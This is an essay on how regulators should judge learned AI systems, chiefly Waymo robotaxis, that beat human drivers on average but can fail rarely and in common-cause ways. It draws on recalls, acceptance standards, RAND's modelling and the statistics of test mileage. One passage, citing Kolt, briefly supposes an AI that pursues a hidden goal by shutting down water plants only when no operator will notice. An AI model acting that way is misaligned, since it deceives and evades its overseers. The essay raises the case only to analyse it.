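# Regulating AI systems that usually outperform the alternatives but can fail catastrophically

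## Learned systems that do better on average and fail rarely but badly

Some machines now do a job better, on average, than the people they replace, but on rare occasions fail in ways that those people mostly would not. Robotaxis are the clearest case in late 2026. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance on city streets. Yet California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has barred its cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Waymo and the DMV can both be right, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Even if a comparison covered every road and showed that the cars were safer overall, they could still be dangerous near road works.

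### The terms

A *learned system* gets its behaviour mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. For example, engineers train the object detector in a self-driving car on a great many labelled pictures of cars, pedestrians and trees. Training adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its labels match the engineers' labels, so nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The car also has hand-written code around the trained parts, so a software fault may lie in either.

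A *failure mode* is a particular way a system goes wrong under certain conditions. Waymo described one in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and continued into the construction zone.

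A *catastrophic failure* is one that causes very large or irreversible harm. The 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown in a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, qualifies because death is irreversible. The freeway incursions caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not qualify. Each law that uses the idea sets its own threshold, and some set it far above a single death.

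*Tail risk* is the part of expected harm that comes from rare, very severe events. Expected harm is the sum of each possible event's harm multiplied by its probability. One example of a tail risk is a robotaxi hitting a road crew at freeway speed. The chance of this on any one trip is tiny, and crash statistics don't reflect the risk until such a crash happens.

In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes many copies or safeguards fail together. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes how twenty Cruise robotaxis lost their connection to the company's remote-operations centre and jammed a street, trapping another driver among them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a power cut in San Francisco also caused Waymo cars to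 shut down.

### What an average leaves out

An average weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose, using invented figures, that one mile in 10,000 involves unusual conditions, such as a flood, a police officer waving traffic through, or a lane that closed an hour ago. Human drivers crash once per million ordinary miles and ten times per million unusual ones. A self-driving system crashes 0.1 times per million ordinary miles and 1,000 times per million unusual ones. Over all miles, human drivers average about 1.0 crashes per million and the system about 0.2. The system therefore crashes about one-fifth as often as human drivers overall, even though it crashes 100 times as often in unusual conditions.

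A driving system can crash less often overall but more often in unusual situations, such as those involving road workers, firefighters or children getting off school buses. These people may then face more risk than before so that everyone else can face less. That is a problem unless total crashes are all that matters.

Real crash data show a much milder version of this unevenness. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers overall. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Each of these figures is an average over a whole city. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026)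 reports an argument by Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public-relations material that plays down edge cases. He is right that aggregates leave out such cases, but that alone is not evidence that the cases are bad enough to reverse the overall result.

Severe failures create a worse difficulty, because a good safety record can hide the risk of one. Suppose the human operators of a service injure 100 people a year. A machine that replaces them injures 5, but each year it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that injures 100,000. Its expected harm is 5 + 100,000/1,000 = 105 injuries a year, slightly worse than the human operators. Yet in 999 years out of 1,000, the record would show only 5 injuries, a 95% improvement. After ten or twenty such years, a regulator could not distinguish this machine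 from one with no risk of disaster. Nothing suggests that robotaxis carry a disaster risk that large, but their record is limited even for ordinary fatal crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

Training has the same bias towards the common case. The standard method adjusts a system to reduce its average error over the training examples. If a situation makes up one example in a million, getting it completely wrong adds about a millionth of the maximum error to that average, so fixing it barely improves the result. Developers add more examples of rare situations, but only of those someone has thought of.

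Tests often measure average-case performance, the share of typical cases that a system gets right. Worst-case performance is how it behaves in the conditions that suit it least, which a typical test may not include. A system that labels all 10,000 pictures in a test correctly may still go wrong once in every 20,000. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which is a guess, that is one death per 10 billion decisions. Even if the guess is off by a factor of ten in either direction, that rate is far too low for a 10,000-picture test to detect.

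### Why learned systems fail this way

Some conditions are missing from the training data. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus (one with a hinge in the middle). According to Cummings, the car's model estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the readings from the lidar (a laser rangefinder), which had located the bus correctly. Cummings adds that the problem recurs whenever the environment changes, for instance when a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

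Floods are another case. In a letter about a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems, NHTSA (2026) described software that might let a car slow down but still drive into standing water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo traced the problem to an empty car that met an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April.

Missing training data is unlikely to fully explain the freeway incursions, though. Construction zones are common, and Waymo's training data probably included traffic cones. In its filing with NHTSA, the company gave two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the zone. The recognition failure may reflect a gap in the data, but a wrong ranking suggests a different problem, that nobody has a complete specification of good driving.

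An engineer can specify that a brake must stop a car of a given weight from a given speed within a given distance, then test the brake against that specification. "Drive safely" cannot be reduced to a finite list of such requirements. A car should keep out of closed lanes and avoid hazards, for example, but the system also needs a ranking of these two rules for every situation in which they conflict. People rank them using judgement that they cannot fully put into words, so they cannot give an inspector a checklist for it.

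In a Washington University Law Review article on what he calls "algorithmic black swans", the legal scholar Noam Kolt illustrates the general problem with an AI system that is told to cut energy use in water treatment plants and may do so by cutting off their power. The goal is reasonable but incomplete. Kolt distinguishes this from cases where the goal is fine but the system learns to pursue a different one, such as saving energy by shutting plants down only when no operator will notice. A better specification would help with the first problem, but it would not reveal the hidden shutdowns, because there the specification is already correct and the system does not follow it.

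Other failures look senseless to people. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A careless human driver might miss the bus, but stopping for it and then driving on past the signal is a stranger mistake. In another case, reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of the Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that a human driver would mostly have had no trouble with the freeway incidents.

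This oddness matters for regulation because licensing people relies heavily on inference. An examiner watches a teenager drive for less than an hour and concludes that someone who can merge and park will also stop for a fire engine, which the test never included. The inference works because human skills usually go together in familiar ways. It is much weaker for a learned system, because excellent performance at a hard task does not guarantee competence at an easy one. An examiner's sense of what is easy is therefore a poor guide to what to test. Other road users also have trouble predicting where such a system will fail. A driver has no cue to prepare when the car ahead brakes hard for no visible reason. Cummings describes this problem, called "phantom braking", and cites 758 complaints about it that NHTSA had received by May 2022 concerning two Tesla models.

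Finally, every copy runs the same software, so a defect affects every vehicle until the company changes that software. A bad batch of airbags, by contrast, may leave most units sound. Waymo's filing on the construction zones covers 3,871 driving systems and gives the estimated share with the defect as 100%. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two separate recalls in November each covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. One was over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand.

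Human errors are frequent but mostly independent of one another. A driver who looks at his phone in Phoenix does not cause a driver in Los Angeles to look at hers. If 4,000 people each have a 1-in-4,000 chance of driving into a closed lane on any given day, an average of one does so each day, and seven or more do so on the same day about once in 12,000 days, or 33 years. If 4,000 identical machines make this mistake only when they meet a certain trigger, and all meet it together once in 4,000 days, they also average one incursion a day, but all 4,000 incursions happen on the same day.

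Real fleets fall between these extremes, because a defect matters only when a car meets the condition that triggers it, and most of Waymo's cars were nowhere near those cones on 18 May. Human drivers' errors are not perfectly independent either, since black ice, holiday drinking and badly placed signs affect many drivers at once. But human drivers share no internal source of error comparable to the software release that every car in a fleet runs.

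### Three kinds of catastrophe

People use "catastrophic" for events that call for quite different treatment.

A single severe accident is the familiar kind of catastrophic failure. Its harm is roughly limited to the people in or near the vehicle. Police, insurers and courts have dealt with fatal crashes for a century, and statisticians can measure how often a system causes them once it has driven enough miles. The regulator mainly needs to know that rate and whether it is low enough.

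When the same accident repeats across a fleet, the total harm is roughly the harm of one accident multiplied by the number of copies that meet the triggering condition before somebody stops them. How fast the company notices the problem and grounds or corrects every vehicle therefore matters as much as how rare the condition is. Waymo had some warning, because six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, four weeks before the seven Bay Area cars did something similar, and nobody was hurt in between. Companies will not always get such warning, since hundreds of copies could meet a storm, a power cut or a faulty update within the same hour.

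A single society-wide disaster leaves no time for correction and may have no precedent to learn from. Kolt's examples include AI systems that disable critical infrastructure, drug discovery tools used to design chemical weapons, and flaws in a general-purpose model that spread into the many products built on it. He argues that the market will not deal with such risks, because a developer bears only a small part of the cost of such a disaster, and that regulators weighing costs and benefits should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

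This argument's weak point is its evidence. The largest disasters Kolt describes are hypothetical, and he accepts that such events are very hard to forecast, so his case rests on the size of the possible loss rather than on any measured frequency. A critic can object that almost any technology looks intolerable once someone imagines a bad enough accident. Kolt answers that public health and financial regulators already prepare for shocks they cannot predict, and that several unrelated safeguards are worth having even when nobody knows which one will matter. That seems a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't establish how much benefit a regulator should give up to do so. Recent laws on the most capable AI models are aimed mainly at events of this scale, while road-safety law developed around individual crashes.

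### Where a regulator can act

A regulator can demand evidence before approving a system and withhold permission. The California DMV (2021) issues one permit for testing driverless cars and another that companies need before offering them commercially outside a testing programme. Once a system is operating, the regulator can narrow what it may do. Sierra Daily News reported in April 2026 on rules that let the same agency restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it drives in. After harm occurs, the regulator can investigate and make sure the company corrects the defect, while courts and insurers settle who pays. These measures after harm help a good deal with a single crash, and with a fleet if the company corrects the defect before the next accident. They help very little with a societal-scale disaster, because there may be no company left that could pay and no way to undo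 the damage.

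## Deciding how much risk to accept

A regulator that has to approve or refuse a learned system needs an *acceptance standard*, a rule for how much remaining risk is tolerable. The standards in use differ enough that the same self-driving car could pass one and fail another. Several compare the car with a human driver, so the result depends heavily on which driver is chosen for the comparison.

### Safer than which driver?

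The most permissive common standard lets a machine operate if it does less harm than the average human doing the same job. Safety engineers call this *positive risk balance*. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) credits the idea to a German government ethics commission, which held in 2017 that automated driving should be licensed only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving.

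The average human driver is hard to define as a benchmark. Koopman and Widen note that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a car that drives no better than people could look several times safer just by staying on safer roads. A new car might also crash 10% less than the average car because it has automatic emergency braking, even though its computer driver is worse than a person driving that same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. It may already have happened with driver assistance, since an analysis they cite found that early users of one feature crashed 11% more with it on than with it off, after adjustment. The right comparison depends on what the new car replaces. If it replaces an old car, deaths may fall even with a worse driver, because of the new car's other safety features.

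Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at improving road safety overall. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance and careful and competent drivers would cause 60. A machine that causes 80 would meet the average-driver standard but not the careful-driver one.

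The principles are not yet law. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and took responses until 9 September. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final statement should go before Parliament next year. The draft sets careful and competent driving as the minimum standard. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard was too low. The department answers that nobody has defined a higher one, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark, and that extra national requirements would delay the safety benefits.

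The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The first British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, and collision figures will be available only after the cars are on the road. Assessors will look at behaviour, using ten principles that cover areas such as traffic law, hazards, weather and emergency services. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers.

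That is the weakest step in the draft because it relies on the driving examiner's inference, which is much weaker for learned systems. The benchmark is also of little use for assessing common-cause failure, because it describes how one driver behaves. The Act's yearly review of fleet performance might reveal such a fault, but only after approval.

### Standards without a human benchmark

British law on workplaces and hazardous plants instead requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). This means taking every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose society values preventing a death at £2 million. A measure that costs £4 million per death prevented would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it. ALARP would not require a measure that costs £200 million per death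 prevented.

The ALARP standard requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", so a robotaxi company would have to do more than show that its cars outperform human drivers. If a cheap software change would keep the cars out of closed lanes, the company would have to make it. ALARP is much less useful against a failure mode that nobody has found yet, because nobody can estimate what the remedy would cost.

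ALARP usually comes with limits on how much risk is acceptable. According to Brightmine's *R2P2*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and negligible. The boundary between tolerable and unacceptable is in effect a fixed numerical ceiling, which HSE customarily sets at a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public. Aviation has a similar ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

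A ceiling on risk makes sense for a chemical plant, which adds a risk to the neighbourhood, but less sense for a machine that replaces something dangerous. In the United States, road crashes kill about 40,000 of some 340 million people a year, or one in 8,500. A system that cut those deaths by 10% would still exceed a ceiling of one in 10,000, so a regulator who applied it strictly would keep the more dangerous human drivers. In Britain, where crashes kill roughly one person in 40,000 a year, a system three times as deadly as human drivers would pass.

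Some limits are stricter for events that kill many people at once. HSE has proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Its guidance for sites with major-accident hazards, *COMAH Safety Reports*, quotes the principle that judgements about whether a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In practice HSE has been less strict. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing risk reductions when the only concern is how many people could die at once, although operators are expected to take low-cost measures voluntarily.

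### The cost of waiting

A stricter safety standard for self-driving cars usually takes longer to meet, and human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, tried to estimate how many. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model predicts nothing by itself. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, the user supplies the assumptions: how much people will drive, how fast the cars will spread, how safe they are at first and later, how much safer ordinary cars become, and whether cars already sold can take upgrades. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets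 out two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

| | Early start | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before sale |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore costs about 520,000 lives. Across all 500 scenarios, the earlier start saved more lives in the long run every time, and in the short run most of the time. The early cars save lives for twenty extra years, and they also improve faster, because the model's authors assumed that the cars learn mainly by driving. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND discloses this and says he had no influence on the work.)

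Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but more recent evidence casts doubt on this. In 2025 Waymo claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Its fleet is a few thousand vehicles, a tiny share of American traffic. The 91% is the company's own figure, but if it is even roughly right, a small fleet can be enough to improve a system well past the 75% mark. Waiting for 75% would then take less time and do less harm than in the model. It would still carry some risk, since the small fleet has to drive on public roads.

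The model's published list of inputs does not include common-cause failures. In the two scenarios above, a fleet-wide failure that killed 10,000 people would have to happen 52 times in fifty years to cancel the advantage of starting early, counting only failures that waiting would have prevented. Where the two policies produce nearly equal results, a single such failure could reverse their ranking.

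Public backlash is the more serious threat. Kalra herself said that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and that the right answer probably lies somewhere between the two policies. In the worst case, a crash soon after launch would lead to a permanent ban on self-driving cars. Early release would then save almost no lives, compared with 1.1 million if no ban followed. Waiting would save 580,000, assuming it carried no risk of a ban. Waiting would therefore save more lives on average only if early release had more than about a 47% chance of causing a permanent ban.

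A temporary halt does less damage than a permanent one. If a crash took the cars off the road in 2020 and nearly perfect ones returned in 2040, the outcome would be about the same as waiting until 2040 to introduce them, unless the episode had also put buyers off or slowed the engineering. California's freeway ban on Waymo is much narrower than either kind of halt.

Koopman and Widen argue against the bolder claim that society should accept more deaths now to get safe cars sooner. They object that present road users would carry extra risk for the sake of future ones, who may never benefit. This objection mostly doesn't apply to RAND's 10% threshold, because cars that meet it would be safer than the average driver from the start. But a regulator would have to be able to verify a 10% gain before release.

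### Pricing a rare disaster

Suppose an existing practice kills 100 people a year. A new system would kill 20 a year in ordinary accidents, but each year it also has a probability *p* of a fleet-wide failure that kills 10,000. Its expected deaths per year are 20 + 10,000*p*, which equals 100 when *p* = 0.008, or one such failure every 125 years on average. If every death counts equally, the regulator should approve the system whenever *p* is below 0.008.

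Many people would hesitate to approve something likely to kill 10,000 people about every 130 years. One way to account for their reluctance is to multiply deaths in a disaster by some weight. Another is to raise the number killed in a single event to a power above one, so that the weight grows with the size of the event. Ordinary deaths, which happen one at a time, still count as one each.

| How the disaster counts | 10,000 deaths count as | Break-even *p* | Once in |
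|---|---|---|---|
| Every death equally | 10,000 | 0.008 | 125 years |
| Ten times as heavily | 100,000 | 0.0008 | 1,250 years |
| Deaths to the power 1.5 | 1 million | 0.00008 | 12,500 years |
| Deaths squared | 100 million | 0.0000008 | 1.25 million years |

The choice of weight can matter more than any engineering measurement. HSE's figure of once in 5,000 years is 40 times stricter than the unweighted break-even, and it applies to 50 or more deaths rather than 10,000.

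Giving extra weight to catastrophic deaths can also lead to more deaths overall. At *p* = 0.004 the new system's expected deaths are 60 a year, 40 fewer than under the existing practice. With the tenfold weight its score is 20 + 400 = 420, so the regulator refuses it. The regulator has some reasons to refuse, since ten thousand deaths at once would swamp hospitals, and grounding the fleet afterwards might leave a city without transport. But a regulator can estimate those harms and add them to the sum. Adding further weight purely because the deaths happen together is much harder to justify when it leads to 40 more expected deaths a year.

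A better reason for caution is that nobody knows *p*. Suppose a panel thinks there is an 80% chance that *p* is 0.001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.05. The likelier value is well below 0.008, but the average is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108, which gives 128 expected deaths a year, more than under the existing practice. The regulator should refuse this system even without giving disasters special weight, unless the developer can produce evidence that rules out the 0.05 figure. Such evidence is very hard to produce before approval.

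### Who bears the risk

Even an accurate count of deaths doesn't show who dies. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines every American car becoming driverless overnight. Deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He stresses that he does not expect this to happen. A regulator who relied only on positive risk balance would have to count this outcome as a success, though hardly anyone else would.

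Milder versions, such as new danger for road workers who gain little from robotaxis, are realistic. Koopman proposes replacing the single total with several thresholds and requiring a system to meet every one. For instance, it must be no worse than human drivers overall, and it must not substantively raise the risk to any identifiable group. Under the gentler British draft, self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. A 2020 European Commission ethics report, which Koopman and Widen cite, would not allow any group's risk to rise at all.

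The main reply is that refusing the system also harms people. In Koopman's scenario, keeping human drivers means 30,000 more deaths a year. Nobody can identify those people or the schoolchildren in advance, and police reports identify both afterwards. Many of the people who die under the existing practice are vulnerable too. *Automated vehicles* repeats Waymo's claim of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. If that held in Britain, blocking the cars to protect pedestrians would make most of them less safe. It might still protect road workers, who are too few to noticeably affect a figure for all pedestrians.

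An absolute ban on raising anyone's risk seems too strong. It would reject a system that saved 30,000 people and killed one additional road worker, and if a regulator divides the public into enough groups, some will do worse by chance. The qualifiers "substantively" and "disproportionate" avoid this result, but they bring back the trade-off that Koopman wanted thresholds to exclude, because someone still has to decide how many extra deaths among road workers are substantive.

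Regulators seldom have to choose between approving a system without conditions and rejecting it. If self-driving cars have a fault that endangers road workers, for example, regulators can keep the cars out of work zones until the company fixes it, which would prevent only a few journeys. If no such solution exists, the case for approval is stronger when the people facing the new risk also benefit substantially, as road workers do if they drive home among safer cars.

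### How much safer the public wants machines to be

People often say that they want machines to be much safer than humans. In December 2024 DG Cities, a British consultancy, asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use an automated vehicle at various levels of safety. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports that only 3.7% would use one slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. That rose to 36.8% if the vehicle was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer, and about three in four if it was much safer. A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues found greater demands, according to Koopman and Widen. It put the tolerable level at four to five times as safe as a human driver and the broadly acceptable level at a hundred times as safe.

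Drivers' opinions of themselves explain some of this. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which most respondents rated their own driving above average. They may assume that a system described as "safer than the average driver" would still be less safe than they are.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most thought the average driver was an unacceptable benchmark, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once it was clear that this meant a higher standard. One participant thought machines deserved the leniency that people already give human drivers. The sample was not representative, and the organisers had shown participants a graph with the careful and competent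 driver as the "golden standard", which may have made them more likely to accept that benchmark.

People are far less demanding when asked other questions. In a second DG Cities survey, from February 2025, support for introducing the vehicles widely almost doubled when the question specified a 10% cut in deaths and serious injuries instead of no change. Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* reports that even a 5% cut raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters. These cuts look much smaller than a hundredfold improvement, but vehicles that did a fifth of all driving would have to be about 50% safer than the drivers they replaced to cut the national total by 10%.

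Answers this sensitive to wording should not bind a regulator. In the December survey, 92% of respondents also underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey study covering 17 countries, points out that opinion may also change with the news. And people who are willing to ride in an autonomous car are accepting a risk to themselves, while a regulator also has to decide how much risk pedestrians face.

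But the public bears the risk, mostly without having agreed to it, and a regulator who ignores its views risks the backlash that Kalra feared. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes a reasonable compromise for hazardous plants, in which Parliament decides the public attitude to risk with advice from experts and after consulting those who stand to gain or lose. Public views deserve most weight on questions of value, such as whether new danger to children is worse than the same danger to passengers. They are a poor basis for deciding how many times safer a system must be than the alternative. DG Cities described safety as a single level, so its results cannot show how people would trade everyday deaths against a rare disaster. A regulator that insisted on a hundredfold improvement would also have to refuse the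 system in the worked example even if *p* were zero, and 80 more people would die each year than if it had approved the system.

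## What testing before approval can prove

A regulator who doesn't know how often a system fails can ask the developer to test it until the failure rate is clear. This works well for common failures. Measuring how often a system causes deaths usually takes more testing than a developer can do before approval, and measuring how often it causes disasters would take centuries.

### How many clean miles

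Suppose a self-driving car completes every test mile without a failure, the best result it could have. Let *R*, its reliability, be the probability that it gets through any one mile without failing. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent, the probability of *n* clean miles in a row is *Rⁿ*. A regulator wants this number to be small for any car that deserves to be refused, since otherwise a bad car could pass by luck. If the regulator tolerates a 5% chance of that, the confidence level *C* is 95%, and

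*Rⁿ* = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives the number of clean miles needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

To show with 95% confidence that a rare failure occurs below a given rate, a developer needs a failure-free test whose length is about three divided by that rate. For example, showing that a fault occurs less than once in a million miles takes about three million miles without it.

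*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, applied the formula to road deaths. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R* is 0.9999999891 and *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It isn't the probability that a car that passes the test is safer than human drivers. A safer car can also easily fail. A car twice as safe as human drivers would pass only about 22% of the time, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. A death during testing therefore doesn't prove that a car is worse than human drivers, but it does raise the mileage needed for the same claim to about 435 million.

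A lower confidence level makes the test shorter. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components. At that level, the test would take about 64 million miles, but a car as deadly as the average driver would pass half the time.

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, testers have to observe some failures. A count of *x* failures has a standard deviation of roughly √*x*, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√*x*. A 20% margin therefore requires about 96 failures. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, a test that measured deaths this precisely would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and about 96 people would die.

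Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Their results, all at 95% confidence, are in miles:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in testing | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
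| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Smaller improvements take far more driving to detect. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles, and by the same formula a car that is 10% safer would need about 51 billion. No regulator could therefore confirm from deaths in test driving that a car had met the 10% threshold in Kalra's later work with Groves.

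### Centuries without a disaster

The same formula works with years in place of miles. In the worked example on rare disasters, the regulator should approve the new system if the yearly probability of a fleet-wide disaster is below 0.008. Showing this with 95% confidence takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.992), or about 373 years without a disaster. If disaster deaths count ten times as heavily, the break-even probability falls to 0.0008 and the wait rises to more than 3,700 years.

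Testing more cars reveals only some kinds of failure sooner. Ten thousand cars encounter ten times as many flooded roads as a thousand cars do, so they reveal a flooding fault sooner. But a faulty update sent to every car on the same night is one event, however many cars receive it. For such common-cause failures, a year of driving by 10,000 identical cars provides closer to one year of evidence than to 10,000 years.

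### A million miles in California

Some regulators set a minimum number of test miles anyway. California requires a company to test driverless heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before commercial use, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026). For lighter vehicles, each phase is 50,000 miles. The draft rules, which closed for public comment in December 2025, set the same million-mile minimum for heavy trucks, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*.

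The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets a truck company count up to 400,000 miles driven outside the state toward each phase if it submits the reports California would have required. To change the operating conditions in its permit, the company must drive 250,000 more miles.

These distances are too short to prove much about deaths. A million miles without a death shows, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 300 per 100 million miles, or 275 times the human average. A truck 100 times as deadly as the average vehicle would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing the million miles without killing anyone.

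The DMV's million-mile rule makes more sense as a way to expose ordinary faults than as a statistical test, since it doesn't require the miles to be free of crashes or deaths. A million miles without a reported crash would show that the crash rate is at most about 1.6 times the human one, which is useful to know. The DMV also requires companies to report collisions, hard braking and system failures from testing, and to submit a safety case. But the public, or a company's marketing department, could mistake a million miles for proof of safety.

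### Waymo's 271 million miles

A company can collect miles much more easily once it is carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where 58 were expected.

Luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large. With 3 crashes observed, the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as 9, which would still be about 85% below the human figure of 58. It is harder to tell whether 58 is the right number to compare with.

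Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash in the same areas from police records and official estimates of miles driven. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot between neighbourhoods. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. For the serious-injury comparison, it doesn't adjust for human crashes not reported to the police, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

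Other choices in the comparison may favour Waymo. Its cars mostly do not drive in snow, although the human figures come from the same places and so also include little snow. The comparison does not adjust for time of day. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match police data, which do not list untouched vehicles. This excludes crashes that the car may have contributed to by behaving strangely, for example by stopping suddenly and causing two other drivers to collide.

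The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. If such drivers had half as many serious crashes as average, the expected number would be 29, and Waymo's 3 would still be 90% lower. New cars seem to explain little of the gap. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

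Waymo had an interest in the result, and it chose the method, made the comparison and published the findings itself. Peer-reviewed journals have published the underlying method, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, which is a good check on the arithmetic but a weaker one on the choice of comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's finding of a 68% lower crash rate supports the direction of Waymo's result, but not its size. Koopman's criticism that totals like these can hide edge cases applies even if every number is correct.

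The reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The published figures do not show which vehicle hit the other. Sudden braking by the Waymo cars might explain part of the difference, or human drivers may still be running into Waymo cars as they do other cars.

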